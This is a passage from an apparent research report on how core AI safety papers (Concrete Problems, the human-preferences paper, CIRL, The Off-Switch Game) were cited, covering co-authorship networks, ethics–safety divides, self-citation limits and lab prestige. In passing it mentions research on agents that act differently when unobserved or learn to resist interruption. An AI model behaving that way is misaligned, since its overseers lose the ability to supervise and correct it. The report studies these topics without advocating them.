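Lawrence Chan, who had worked at the same Berkeley centre, took a position between them. He agreed that LessWrong had discussed CIRL a lot, but thought much of the discussion was uncharitable and that most commenters probably hadn't read the paper. He added that academic reviewers had often made the same mistake of treating a framework as an algorithm.

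All three were describing their own experience, not measuring how the paper was received. Habryka could be right about the amount of attention and Hadfield-Menell about its quality. Someone could check Habryka's count and classify a sample of the posts by whether they address the paper or Russell's public statements.

### Why preference learning spread further

No dated citation total for CIRL is available to compare with the preferences paper's 4,803, but CIRL seems to have had less practical use than the preferences paper. Laidlaw and colleagues call assistance games "a poorly studied method" for training AI assistants and name only six earlier works that explored small versions, two of them older than CIRL. They have an interest in presenting the field as neglected, but companies did make RLHF a standard part of training chatbots, and no comparable adoption of CIRL is apparent.

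The amount of computation required may explain some of the difference. *The Oversight Game* cites a 2014 proof that choosing the best action for an assistant that must infer a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete, which means computers probably can't do it efficiently in general. But people often use approximate solutions to hard problems, as they did for the Minecraft assistant. The computation required would have discouraged readers more if they believed they needed an exact answer.

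CIRL also lacked a ready-made training method, whereas the preferences paper explained what to ask people and how to train on their answers. An assistance game requires a model of how a person will respond to the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues had to record people playing Minecraft and compare eight such models before choosing one. A robotics group might do this for a single task, but it would be much harder for a general-purpose assistant.

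Language models may have widened the gap. Basic RLHF only requires people to compare two answers to the same question, which is easy. For an assistance game, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest collecting task descriptions, having one language model play the user, and having another judge whether the assistant completed the task. They expect such an assistant to ask more clarifying questions, but they only outlined the idea.

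These explanations are hypotheses, and they are hard to separate because the method that needed fewer resources and was easier to run also suited language models. Robotics papers from 2018 and 2019 would help separate them, since chatbots can't have influenced what those papers cited. If roboticists already preferred the preferences paper then, resource demands or the lack of a procedure to follow is more likely the cause. If they cited the two papers about equally, language models probably account for much of the later difference.

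## Did fairness and ethics researchers take the papers up?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, is the largest study of how AI safety and AI ethics research relate. It found that safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, but it did not examine citations. Evidence about citations has to come from smaller studies and individual papers, including a critique of *Concrete Problems* by two accountability researchers.

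### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. They narrowed the collection in two steps:

1. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. This left 11,831.
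2. A language model read each title and abstract and judged whether the main contribution was to safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Each paper's label came from its keywords. A paper that contains "reward hacking" and "red teaming" but no ethics keyword counts as pure safety. If it also contains "gender bias", it counts as mixed. Under this rule, 2,874 papers were safety, 2,959 ethics and 609 mixed. Authors got their labels the same way, from all their papers together.

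Homophily was 83.1% in the network of authors, which includes the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the set. It was 71.2% in a second network, which links papers that share an author. One person can cause much of this difference, because someone who writes a safety paper with one group and an ethics paper with another links the two papers even if the groups never meet.

Roytburg and Miller compared these figures with two null models, which are randomised versions of the network. The first keeps every link and shuffles the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The second keeps each author's number of links but rewires them at random. After running each model 1,000 times, they concluded that chance was very unlikely to produce so much separation (p < 0.01). By a rough calculation from their figures, about 51% of links would stay within a field if authors ignored field when choosing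 co-authors.

The 83.1% probably doesn't describe everyone in the network, though. More than half of the authors, 2,328 of the 4,564, are mixed. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within their own field. Those percentages combine to exactly 83.1% if every link joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each, so they seem to have dropped the mixed authors from this calculation or assigned each one to safety or ethics. If they dropped them, the figure leaves out the people most likely to work in both fields.

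Roytburg and Miller also took pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, found the shortest chain of co-authors between the two, and worked out how many of these chains ran through the best-connected people. These results rank authors, but the abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of papers, and the version published in July 2026 repeats this.

| Share of chains that run through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
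|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The top 5% would carry almost as many chains if the labels were random. A few people in this network have many co-authors, and short chains tend to run through them whichever fields the chains connect. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1%'s share fell to zero, which they took as a sign that the connection is fragile. But the share also fell to zero in both randomised networks.

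Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. This gap is also less striking than it first looks, because only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were that close. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly nearer to safety researchers than to one another.

### What collaboration can't show

Roytburg and Miller did not use citations because, they argued, citations are noisy, run in one direction, and are an imperfect measure of how a work was received, whereas writing a paper with someone shows full engagement with that person's research. Those are good reasons in a study of collaboration. But the direction of a citation is useful for studying who read the core papers, and Roytburg and Miller accept that their method misses the influence that citations record.

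Their data also start in 2020, when all ten core papers were already out, so an ethics researcher's 2017 response to *Concrete Problems* wouldn't appear in them.

Some of the measured separation may come from the choice of keywords. Roytburg and Miller chose their safety terms by consulting surveys that cover the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, and their list includes "reward hacking", "scalable oversight" and "distributional shift". If a fairness researcher read the core papers and started writing about reward hacking, her new papers would be classed as mixed or pure safety. She would then no longer count as a pure ethics researcher, so that group would shrink as more of its members took up the core papers' topics.

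Silva and Oduro (2026) later checked the classification in *Whose Safety?*, using another language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They defined safety more narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Among the papers in both studies, they agreed with 81.1% of the earlier study's ethics classifications but only 27.3% of its safety ones. They put 31.0% of the papers it had classified as safety under reliability and explanation, and 32.1% under general machine learning. Much of the gap that Roytburg and Miller measured may therefore be between ethics and ordinary technical research.

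### How often ethics papers mention safety

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, comes closer to measuring citations because the authors used a language model to check the full text of papers for references to the other field. Their ethics collection contains all 1,775 papers since 2018 from the two main ethics conferences, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). About 75% of these papers never refer to AI safety research, 21% refer to it without discussing its positions in any depth, and only 4% discuss them in some depth.

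The quarter that mention safety come to about 440 papers. Even if all of them cited *Concrete Problems*, they would account for only about 12% of the 3,661 citations that Google Scholar listed in late 2025. Ethics research as a whole could account for more, because most of it appears elsewhere. Silva and Oduro found 65.8% of their ethics papers at machine learning and language conferences.

When researchers in the two fields engage with each other, they often discuss whose values a system should follow. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found reward modelling in 25% of the papers that try to connect the fields and 38% of those that attack the other side, compared with 10% of the papers that do neither. They found robustness to attack in none of the papers in the first two groups. So if ethics researchers cite any core paper for its substance, the one on human preferences is a good candidate. But the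 first group has only 59 papers and the second only 32, and both include papers by safety researchers.

### A critique based on real failures

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) took three of the agenda's five problems and found real failures that seemed to fit each one. Both worked at New York University's AI Now Institute. They cite nothing later than 2020, so they probably wrote the paper before ChatGPT and years before they posted it.

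For safe exploration, they chose two fatal crashes. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona failed to identify a pedestrian and killed her while its operator was looking at a phone. Managers could check how operators behaved but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot didn't distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system, but had come to rely on it too heavily to react.

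Raji and Dobbe connect the Uber crash with the "absent supervisor" problem in the AI safety gridworlds, and the Tesla crash with *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Neither comparison is very close. The gridworld tests whether an agent behaves differently when nobody is watching, and Orseau and Armstrong asked whether a program would learn to resist interruption, but neither car did anything to escape supervision. The poor fit still supports Raji and Dobbe's main point, because these core papers had little to offer on working safety features that people neglect.

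Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve the company's film recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private records. They argue that companies sometimes know about the harm and accept it because it falls on people with less power, whereas side effects are usually described as harm the designer didn't anticipate. They also count the harm done in building a system, such as poor pay for the people who label its data. Amodei and colleagues had limited their agenda to accidents, so Raji and Dobbe are objecting more to its scope than to its contents.

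For scalable oversight, they describe a cancer centre in Houston that spent $62 million over five years on an IBM Watson tool meant to recommend treatments. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the tool relied on guidelines and published studies. In 2018, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines after a new drug was approved based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The programme closed without any doctor trusting the tool enough to use it on patients.

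Raji and Dobbe concluded that safety researchers should study mistakes in building and maintaining systems as well as flaws in their design. They wanted researchers to derive safety problems from real cases and to let the people affected help decide what counts as safe. They chose only a handful of cases, which can't show how common these failures are, and they call their paper an initial investigation. They did more than cite *Concrete Problems* in passing, since their paper would not exist without it.

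Dobbe later drew on an older tradition. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) rely on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in software-controlled systems. In this tradition, safety depends on the whole system, including its managers and users, so nobody can establish it by examining the software alone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which looks for lessons for responsible AI in past disasters, lists at least nine of Leveson's works. Researchers who came to study AI accidents through Leveson's work already had a literature to build on, so they needed the core papers less.

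### Lighter uses of *Concrete Problems*

Other studies from neighbouring fields that cite the paper rely on it less. Roytburg and Miller cite it as the work that turned the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda, and again when they explain how they chose their safety keywords. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used it as one of four surveys to identify safety laboratories and researchers whose papers belonged in their collection. The paper was more than background because it helped both studies define what counts as safety research, but neither uses its technical proposals.

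*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) cites Amodei and colleagues for the definition of reward hacking, then uses the idea to propose that financial firms review a reward function as strictly as any other risk policy before using it. It also cites a formal definition from 2022, so the proposal doesn't depend on the older citation.

The first two of these papers study the divide, and the third is about financial risk controls. Raji and Dobbe are the only clear example here of accountability researchers building on a core paper. Silva and Oduro criticise the safety field at length from an ethics perspective but cite none of the ten core papers.

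### Distraction, or advice that engineers can't use?

Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments they think lie behind the separation, although they don't test either. The first is that worrying about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from harm that AI is already doing, especially to marginalised people. Silva and Oduro make a version of this argument, objecting that the safety field treats racism as less serious than the prospect of superintelligence. They cite an interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton ranked bias and discrimination below the threat of machines replacing humans.

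In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that fear of losing control over AI assumes that AI works, when many systems in use don't. They begin with a Michigan computer system that falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of benefit fraud, including that of a man who had to file for bankruptcy. AI systems have become far more capable since 2022, so the claim that such fears are premature is now harder to defend, but the paper's examples of faulty public services don't depend on that claim.

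The second argument, from the engineering side, is that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right but doesn't specify what an engineer should change in a model. Some accountability researchers have made a similar point. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) noted that at least 63 initiatives had published principles for AI, but the industry lacked proven methods for applying them. They proposed an audit procedure for companies to follow during development, drawing on practices from aerospace, medicine and finance.

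The second argument could explain why safety researchers don't use ethics research, but it can't explain why ethics researchers don't cite *Concrete Problems*. It also describes only part of the ethics field. Silva and Oduro found that 68.5% of ethics papers rely on automated metrics, so much of this work is already in a form that engineers recognise.

Ethics researchers rarely make the distraction argument in their conference papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only 1.48% of ethics papers, or about 26, openly reject the safety field's framing. The argument could still explain the missing citations, since researchers who think a subject is a distraction may simply ignore it.

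The paper counts also don't show that safety has crowded out ethics. According to Silva and Oduro, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5% and 7% of all accepted papers, while safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers they counted were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. But the distraction argument is also about funding and political attention, which these figures don't measure.

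The evidence doesn't favour either argument, and a difference in subject matter may explain more of the gap. Of Silva and Oduro's ethics papers, 42% are about fairness and discrimination, and another 23% are about privacy and surveillance. Someone who tests whether a hiring system treats women fairly has little use for a paper about off switches or safe exploration, whatever they think of the authors' motives.

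## How much of the citing came from the safety community itself?

Ethics conferences can account for only a small part of the citations to the core papers, but the safety community could account for much more. Its members had the strongest reasons to read these papers, and a small group whose members keep citing each other can make a paper look more widely read than it is.

Self-citation here can mean authors citing their own earlier work, as Christiano, Brown and Amodei did when they applied the preferences method to text, or members of a community citing one another. Nobody appears to have counted either kind for any core paper. But several estimates exist of how many papers the community has written, and that number limits how many citations it could have supplied.

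### A limit from the number of papers

If the safety community has written N papers and *Concrete Problems* has C citations, the community's share of those citations is at most N / C, because each citing paper counts only once.

Riedel and Deibel released their database in December 2020, partly to help donors judge safety organisations by their research. They listed 17 organisations, including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI, and tried to find all the formal research those organisations had produced since 2016. The limit of 7% for *Concrete Problems* is based on the roughly 360 papers they found.

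The true share from these 360 papers must be lower, because they can't all have cited *Concrete Problems*. Some were about forecasting or government policy, where it was of little use. If a third of them cited it, the share would be 2.4%. Searching the 360 reference lists would replace that guess with a count, and would take about twelve hours at two minutes per list.

The community's share today could still be above 7%, because the database stops in 2020 and the papers have been cited since then. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which follows the field into the first half of 2026, maps about 115 organisations. That is nearly seven times as many as Riedel and Deibel list, though its criteria may be less strict.

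Even before 2021, some safety researchers worked outside the 17 organisations. Riedel and Deibel found 92 technical safety papers from 2019, 19 of them from outside, and 82 from 2020, 32 of them from outside. They searched less thoroughly for outside papers, so the real number of those was probably higher in both years.

### Whose work counts as safety research?

Riedel and Deibel left out papers that researchers would have written anyway, so they had to judge why each paper was written. A paper could be included without mentioning transformative AI, since some researchers work in places where colleagues would find the subject too weird. Riedel and Deibel admitted that judging motive was subjective, but without such a rule they would have had to include every paper on adversarial examples.

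One commenter, apparently Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, objected that the rule favoured known safety organisations. The database listed most of DeepMind's work on resisting adversarial examples but left out university papers on almost identical topics. It included only one of two robustness papers that Dan Hendrycks published in the same year, the one with DeepMind co-authors. The commenter suspected that people who try to judge researchers' motives end up relying on the employer's brand.

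He used verification as an example, which means proving that a neural network will behave correctly for a whole range of inputs. Steinhardt thought that if a few people at MIRI had worked on verification and academics had ignored them, their papers would have qualified for the database. In fact, two early university papers had shown promising ways to do it, and many other researchers had followed. Steinhardt, who had co-written one of those papers, thought this was clearly better than the imaginary MIRI case, yet the database had left out the other paper.

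Riedel accepted that the database was probably inconsistent. He added the missing papers that Steinhardt had named, but expected to drop them at the next review, along with most of the similar DeepMind papers. He was a layman working on a side project and couldn't tell which papers were important. He said he would also leave out the hypothetical MIRI papers if he noticed the inconsistency, though he found it easier to recognise a paper that explained its connection to safety.

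The dispute affects any estimate of self-citation. If a topic stops counting as safety research once other people take it up, the safety community's share of the citations will be lowest for the ideas that spread furthest, partly because of the definition. The preferences paper is an obvious example, since a new paper on training chatbots with human comparisons would probably fail Riedel and Deibel's test.

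Defining safety by subject instead would make the community look much larger and appear to supply many more of the citations. ETO's *How we define AI safety* covers research on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real conditions. That would include the university verification papers and a paper on making a warehouse robot more reliable, even if its authors had never thought about superintelligence.

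### Forum posts

The community has also written many forum posts, which don't add to a paper's citation count. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 707 alignment preprints and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated site that opened in 2018. Posts outnumbered preprints by about three to one, although a typical post is a smaller piece of work than a paper.

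To see what people published where, Kirchner and colleagues used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used an algorithm to sort the lists into five groups. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum, and applied work, such as training agents or language models, as preprints.

Citation indexes therefore probably miss more of the community's readers for a theoretical paper like *The Off-Switch Game* than for the preferences paper, and the gap could be large. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents*, was the most prolific author in the group on the theoretical foundations of alignment, with 154 articles. Even if he had cited his 2016 paper in every one, few of those citations would have reached Google Scholar.

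For the same reason, posts that cite one another can't have raised the totals much. Only papers, reports and theses could do that.

Kirchner and colleagues also looked into the puzzling fall in output after 2019. They had added later preprints to Riedel and Deibel's collection and also found a sharp drop, which they suspected was due to missing papers. They trained a classifier to distinguish alignment preprints from other preprints that the alignment ones cited, then ran it on everything in arXiv's AI section. Once they added the 4,621 preprints it picked out, the number of preprints grew as fast as the number of forum posts.

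This suggests that at least part of the fall came from gaps in the collection, so the 2020 database may be too small even for the years it covers. But given one alignment preprint and one of the others, the classifier would rank them correctly only about 75% of the time. So some of the recovered papers may have been ordinary AI research, which was also growing quickly.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

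A classification from July 2026 gives a fuller picture of recent years. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences: ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and chose one of four categories:

- safety, meaning the risks of frontier systems and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explanation
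- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under safety. The number rose from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026, which was 8.3% of the papers accepted that year before NeurIPS had taken place.

The classification team then searched the first pages and acknowledgements of the safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model checked each match to exclude mere mentions. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a name on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%, though the text of another 45 papers was unavailable. Over the whole period, about 600 papers had a link, roughly a quarter of the total.

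Nine papers is a small sample, and five out of nine is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 21% to 86%. Even 21% is above the 2026 figure, so the fall is probably real. The organisations on the list published more every year, but other researchers' output grew faster.

The team calls its figures a lower bound, because it could miss organisations that weren't on its list or that authors thanked late in an appendix. The figures also have errors in the other direction, because the list includes Google DeepMind and Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal where many people work on other subjects. A paper with an author from either wasn't necessarily motivated by worry about advanced AI.

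Still, most safety papers at these conferences now come from people with no visible tie to a safety organisation. When one of these papers cites *Concrete Problems*, someone classifying citations by subject will attribute the citation to the safety community, but someone classifying by affiliation may attribute it to mainstream machine learning.

Of the 2,328 papers, 2,113 are from 2024 or later and only 114 are from 2019 to 2022, so safety papers at these three conferences can't have supplied many of the citations that the core papers received in their first six years.

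A separate database gives some indication of who cites safety papers. Its compiler, a former trader new to the field, used Anthropic's Claude to find about 350 safety papers, then collected every paper that cited at least three of them. This produced about 8,000 papers, of which Claude confidently classed about 3,000 as safety research. The other 5,000 or so cited safety papers but were not clearly safety research themselves.

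This database covers work since 2020, so it doesn't track citations of the core papers. Some of the 5,000 may also be safety research that Claude couldn't confidently classify. But if most papers that cite three safety papers come from outside the field, then most that cite only one probably do too, such as a robotics paper that mentions *Concrete Problems* in its first paragraph.

### How closed is the community?

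Social science PhD students at Columbia University mapped co-authorship in a smaller set of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, including *Concrete Problems*. They chose the papers by hand to represent what people in the field consider its canon, and checked the selection against reading lists from LessWrong, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and a Harvard course. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

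Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each produced more of these papers than any university. But leading universities ranked well above them on eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for institutions whose collaborators are themselves well connected. The companies work with outsiders less than you would expect from their output.

Over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected group, so the network as a whole isn't split into camps. Fewer than 10% had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up more than 60% of the quarter of authors who most often lie on the shortest paths between others. Most of them had moved between universities, companies and non-profits in mid-career.

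A commenter warned that the universities' position might be an artefact. Fellowship programmes such as MATS pair new researchers with experienced mentors from other institutions, and the students said that fellows might list their graduate programmes as their affiliation. The same commenter thought 200 papers were too few, because MATS alone had contributed to about 185. The students agreed to check both points. Whatever they find, a network of the field's canon can't show how many outsiders read it, because it leaves out people such as a roboticist who cites one of these papers but never writes one.

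Celia Ford's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, makes a stronger case that the community is closed. Ford describes a field that trains, funds and publishes its own researchers, many of whom live in the same few cities and know each other socially. The article discloses Transformer's own tie to the field through its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which authors thanked more often than any other funder in the conference safety papers.

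David Krueger, a co-author of the reward modeling agenda, told Ford that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". In 2023 he had listed the three reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding machine learning conferences: "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me", they didn't know how to write conference papers, and they were too busy.

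People inside the field have made similar complaints. Interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) gave widely varying answers when asked about the safety movement's mistakes, but one of the more common was that it had been too insular.

Some of Transformer's readers disagreed with Ford. One thought most of the critique was a few years out of date, because safety organisations now recruit well beyond their original circles and research takes place in government institutes, start-ups and universities. Another wrote that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tried hard to involve academics. A third reader, who runs a safety programme, agreed with Ford and said the community doesn't spend enough time checking its assumptions.

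The conference figures support the first reader's point about timing. Ford's description fits 2019, when three large conferences accepted a total of nine safety papers, better than it fits 2026. But a community that avoids conferences and writes on its own forum also produces few indexed papers, so such insularity would have kept the core papers' citation totals down in their early years.

### How far self-citation can explain the totals

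None of these collections matches the safety community exactly, but together they indicate how much of the citing could have come from within it. The table adds another collection, from *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Since safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had gathered part of their collection from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The last two columns give the share of the core paper's citations that would come from each collection if every paper in it cited the core paper.

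| Collection | Papers | Limit for *Concrete Problems* (5,000 citations) | Limit for the preferences paper (4,803 citations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel: formal work from 17 safety organisations, 2016–2020 | about 360 | 7% | 7% |
| Conference safety papers with a link to a safety organisation or funder, 2019–2026 | about 600 | 12% | 12% |
| Kirchner and colleagues: alignment preprints up to 2022, without those the classifier added | 707 | 14% | 15% |
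| *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*: safety papers up to July 2025 | 1,780 | 36% | 37% |
| All conference safety papers, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 47% | 48% |
| Database built with Claude: safety papers since 2020 | nearly 4,000 | 80% | 83% |

The collections overlap, so adding the rows would count many papers twice. The first two rows come closest to the community, if that means people with a safety motive, but both miss much of its work. The last two rows contain papers chosen by subject, so many are by outsiders.

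Based on the last row, safety papers could have supplied most of the citations only if nearly every safety paper since 2020 had cited the same paper from 2016 or 2017. If a third of them cited *Concrete Problems*, already a very high rate for one paper, they would account for about 27% of its citations.

The community's own part would be smaller. If a quarter of the nearly 4,000 papers have a link to a safety organisation or funder, as at the conferences, that makes about 1,000 papers. If all of them cited *Concrete Problems*, they would account for 20% of the total citations. A quarter may be too low for preprints, and it leaves out university researchers who share the motive but not the funding. Even if the true share were twice as high, less than half of the citations would come from the community.

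Safety researchers probably account for a minority of the citations to *Concrete Problems*, and for an even smaller share of those to the preferences paper, because people who train language models have a use for its method whatever they think about safety. These are inferences from the size of the field.

The same reasoning gives no useful limit for *The Off-Switch Game*. It has 183 citations, fewer than the number of papers in any row of the table, so all of them could have come from the safety community.

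Self-citation could matter too. In the group of articles on training agents, Kirchner and colleagues counted 34 by Pieter Abbeel, 29 by Anca Dragan and 23 by Stuart Russell, who all co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. These are at most 86 different articles. If all 86 cited *The Off-Switch Game*, they would make up 47% of its citations, whereas 86 citations would be less than 2% of the preferences paper's total. The actual number must be far lower, since some of the articles are older than *The Off-Switch Game* and Abbeel's work is mostly on robot learning. Outsiders cite it too, as the paper by Benavoli and his colleagues shows.

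Self-citation may matter just as much for *Safely Interruptible Agents*, *AI safety via debate* and the reward modeling agenda. All three address problems that few people outside the community were working on at the time, and none offered a method ready for other uses. Without dated totals, though, we can't tell what share of their citations came from the community.

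## Did lab prestige or released code raise the citations?

Most people who cited *Concrete Problems* and the preferences paper probably weren't in the safety community, so something else drew their attention to the papers. Both papers had authors at OpenAI and at one of Google's AI labs. The preferences paper also came with code, which makes a method easier to try.

Citation counts alone can't show whether lab prestige or released code helped. A famous laboratory can hire strong researchers and buy them a lot of computing power, so its papers might attract more citations even if nobody noticed the name. This problem is called confounding, which means that two possible causes occur together and their effects can't be told apart. An experiment avoids it by changing only one thing, for example by hiding the authors' names from some readers. Experiments of this kind have measured reviews and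 publication decisions, but the studies that count citations have only found correlations.

### Hiding the authors' names

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment that the organisers of WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, ran on their own reviewers. They split the reviewers at random into two equal groups and showed the authors' names and employers to only one group. Each paper then went to two reviewers from each group.

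When reviewers could see the names, their odds of giving a positive review were 1.63 times as high for a paper by a famous author, 1.58 times as high for one from a top university and 2.10 times as high for one from a top company. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a reviewer who can't see the names has a 30% chance of liking a paper, the odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. For a top company, multiplying by 2.10 gives odds of 0.90, which is a 47% chance. For a top university, the chance would rise to 40%.

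Some of this gap may have arisen before anyone read a paper, when reviewers used titles and abstracts to bid for the papers they wanted. Reviewers who also saw the authors' names bid for 22% fewer papers and leaned towards those from top universities and companies. Since bids influenced who reviewed what, papers from famous places may have gone to reviewers who were already keen on them.

The result about bidding is the more useful one for the core papers. *Concrete Problems* never went through conference review, so generous reviewers can't have helped it. But a researcher looking through a list of new preprints is in much the same position as a reviewer deciding which papers to bid for, and may also choose partly by the names on them.

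*What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) supports this with a study of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical standards computers use to communicate online. Anyone could propose a standard, and the IETF announced each proposal by email. Between 2000 and 2003, when the clerical staff were busy, they often replaced some of the authors' names with "et al". Readers could still find the full list on the proposal's first page.

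Simcoe and Waguespack counted authors as high-status if they had ever chaired an IETF working group, a job similar to editing a journal. They couldn't simply compare proposals with and without hidden names, because the staff hid more names just before meetings, when a flood of proposals competed for attention. So they measured how much hiding names seemed to hurt proposals by ordinary authors, and subtracted that from the drop for proposals by chairs:

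| Names in the email | No chair among the authors | A chair among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| All visible | 5.5% published | 15.5% published |
| Some hidden (for chairs, the chair's own name) | 0.5% published | 3.9% published |
| Drop | 5 points | 11.6 points |

These percentages come from the simplest version of their model. The extra drop for chairs is 6.6 points, about two-thirds of the ten-point advantage they had when their names were visible. *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), the published version of the study, raises the estimate to as much as three-quarters.

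The result rests on only 127 proposals in which the email hid a chair's name. When Simcoe and Waguespack added the authors' past publications to the model, the effect depended on those publications and no longer on having been a chair. Readers may have used a name as a quick guide to whose proposals were usually good, so the result doesn't show that they were being snobbish.

Names also made no difference to proposals that a working group had in effect commissioned. People read those more carefully, and they had a 47% chance of publication, compared with 7% for the rest. Names seem to matter most when there is too much to read. The IETF received about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each, and hiding a chair's name reduced the number of mailing lists that discussed a proposal.

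The 2009 draft also found a correlation in citations. Other IETF documents cited a published IETF document more if one of its authors had been a chair. There was no such difference in citations from patents, and the results for academic articles were inconclusive. If the same holds in AI, a famous laboratory's name should raise citations most among people who know and respect it. OpenAI's name would then have helped more with machine learning researchers than with people who study accidents or financial risk.

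None of these effects necessarily holds in another field. *The present and future of peer review* describes a similar preference for prestigious institutions among reviewers of medical conference abstracts, but warns that such biases depend heavily on context. According to UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025), a newer field study led by the psychologist Tim Pleskac found that it is harder than many people expect to say whether anonymous review is fairer.

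### Company papers in AI

Most studies that count citations to AI papers find that company papers get more. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) used Microsoft's index of academic papers to compare AI papers published in journals or at conferences since 2012. It covered about 72,000 papers from universities, 1,500 from companies and 3,800 with authors from both. The company papers averaged 83.6 citations, almost five times the university average, and the joint papers averaged 70.

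The fivefold gap depends on which documents Färber and Tampakis included. They removed patents, which companies file in large numbers and which collect few citations, along with everything from before 2012. Before these removals, companies averaged 40.0 citations, roughly double the university average. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) also cites a ratio of about two.

A few famous papers have a large effect on averages like these. BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, had more than 15,000 citations in the data. That is about ten citations for each of the 1,500 company papers, or an eighth of the company average. A University of Toronto paper on a training technique called dropout had almost 20,000, but it added only about 0.3 to the university average because there were many more university papers.

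Medians are less sensitive to such papers, and some earlier studies reviewed by Färber and Tampakis found a gap in medians too. Hagendorff and Meding (2021) found one among 10,000 papers from three leading conferences. Klinger and colleagues (2020) found one among about 90,000 preprints, and the company advantage remained after they controlled for the year, the number of institutions and the mix of topics. However, Hartmann and Henkel (2020) found no significant difference across 15,000 conference articles from 2004 to 2016. Färber and Tampakis suggest that citation habits have changed since then. If they are right, the company advantage appeared at about the time of the first core papers.

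None of these studies can show how much of the advantage comes from the lab's name. Hagendorff and Meding found that university papers covered fashionable topics about two years later than company papers did, and later papers on a popular topic tend to cite the early ones. Another study in the review, by Jurowetzki and colleagues, found that researchers whose work already had a high impact were more likely to leave universities for companies, so their papers might have been cited just as often if they had stayed.

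The Klinger study partly addresses the first problem by adjusting for topic. But a broad topic label would group the preferences paper with hundreds of other reinforcement learning papers, and wouldn't show that it described a method that could later be used to train chatbots.

### Papers with code

Working code lets researchers quickly compare a new method with an old one, and they then cite the old one. Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, found that machine learning papers with available code collected citations faster. He used papers he had tried to reproduce for an earlier study, and estimated how each feature of a paper was related to its yearly citations. He plots the size of the relationship between code and citations but doesn't give a number for it.

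Papers whose results Raff could reproduce also collected citations faster, as did papers with more references per page and more tables. Papers published only at workshops collected them more slowly. Technical reports, which include preprints, did neither better nor worse, so the core papers released only as preprints weren't necessarily at a disadvantage.

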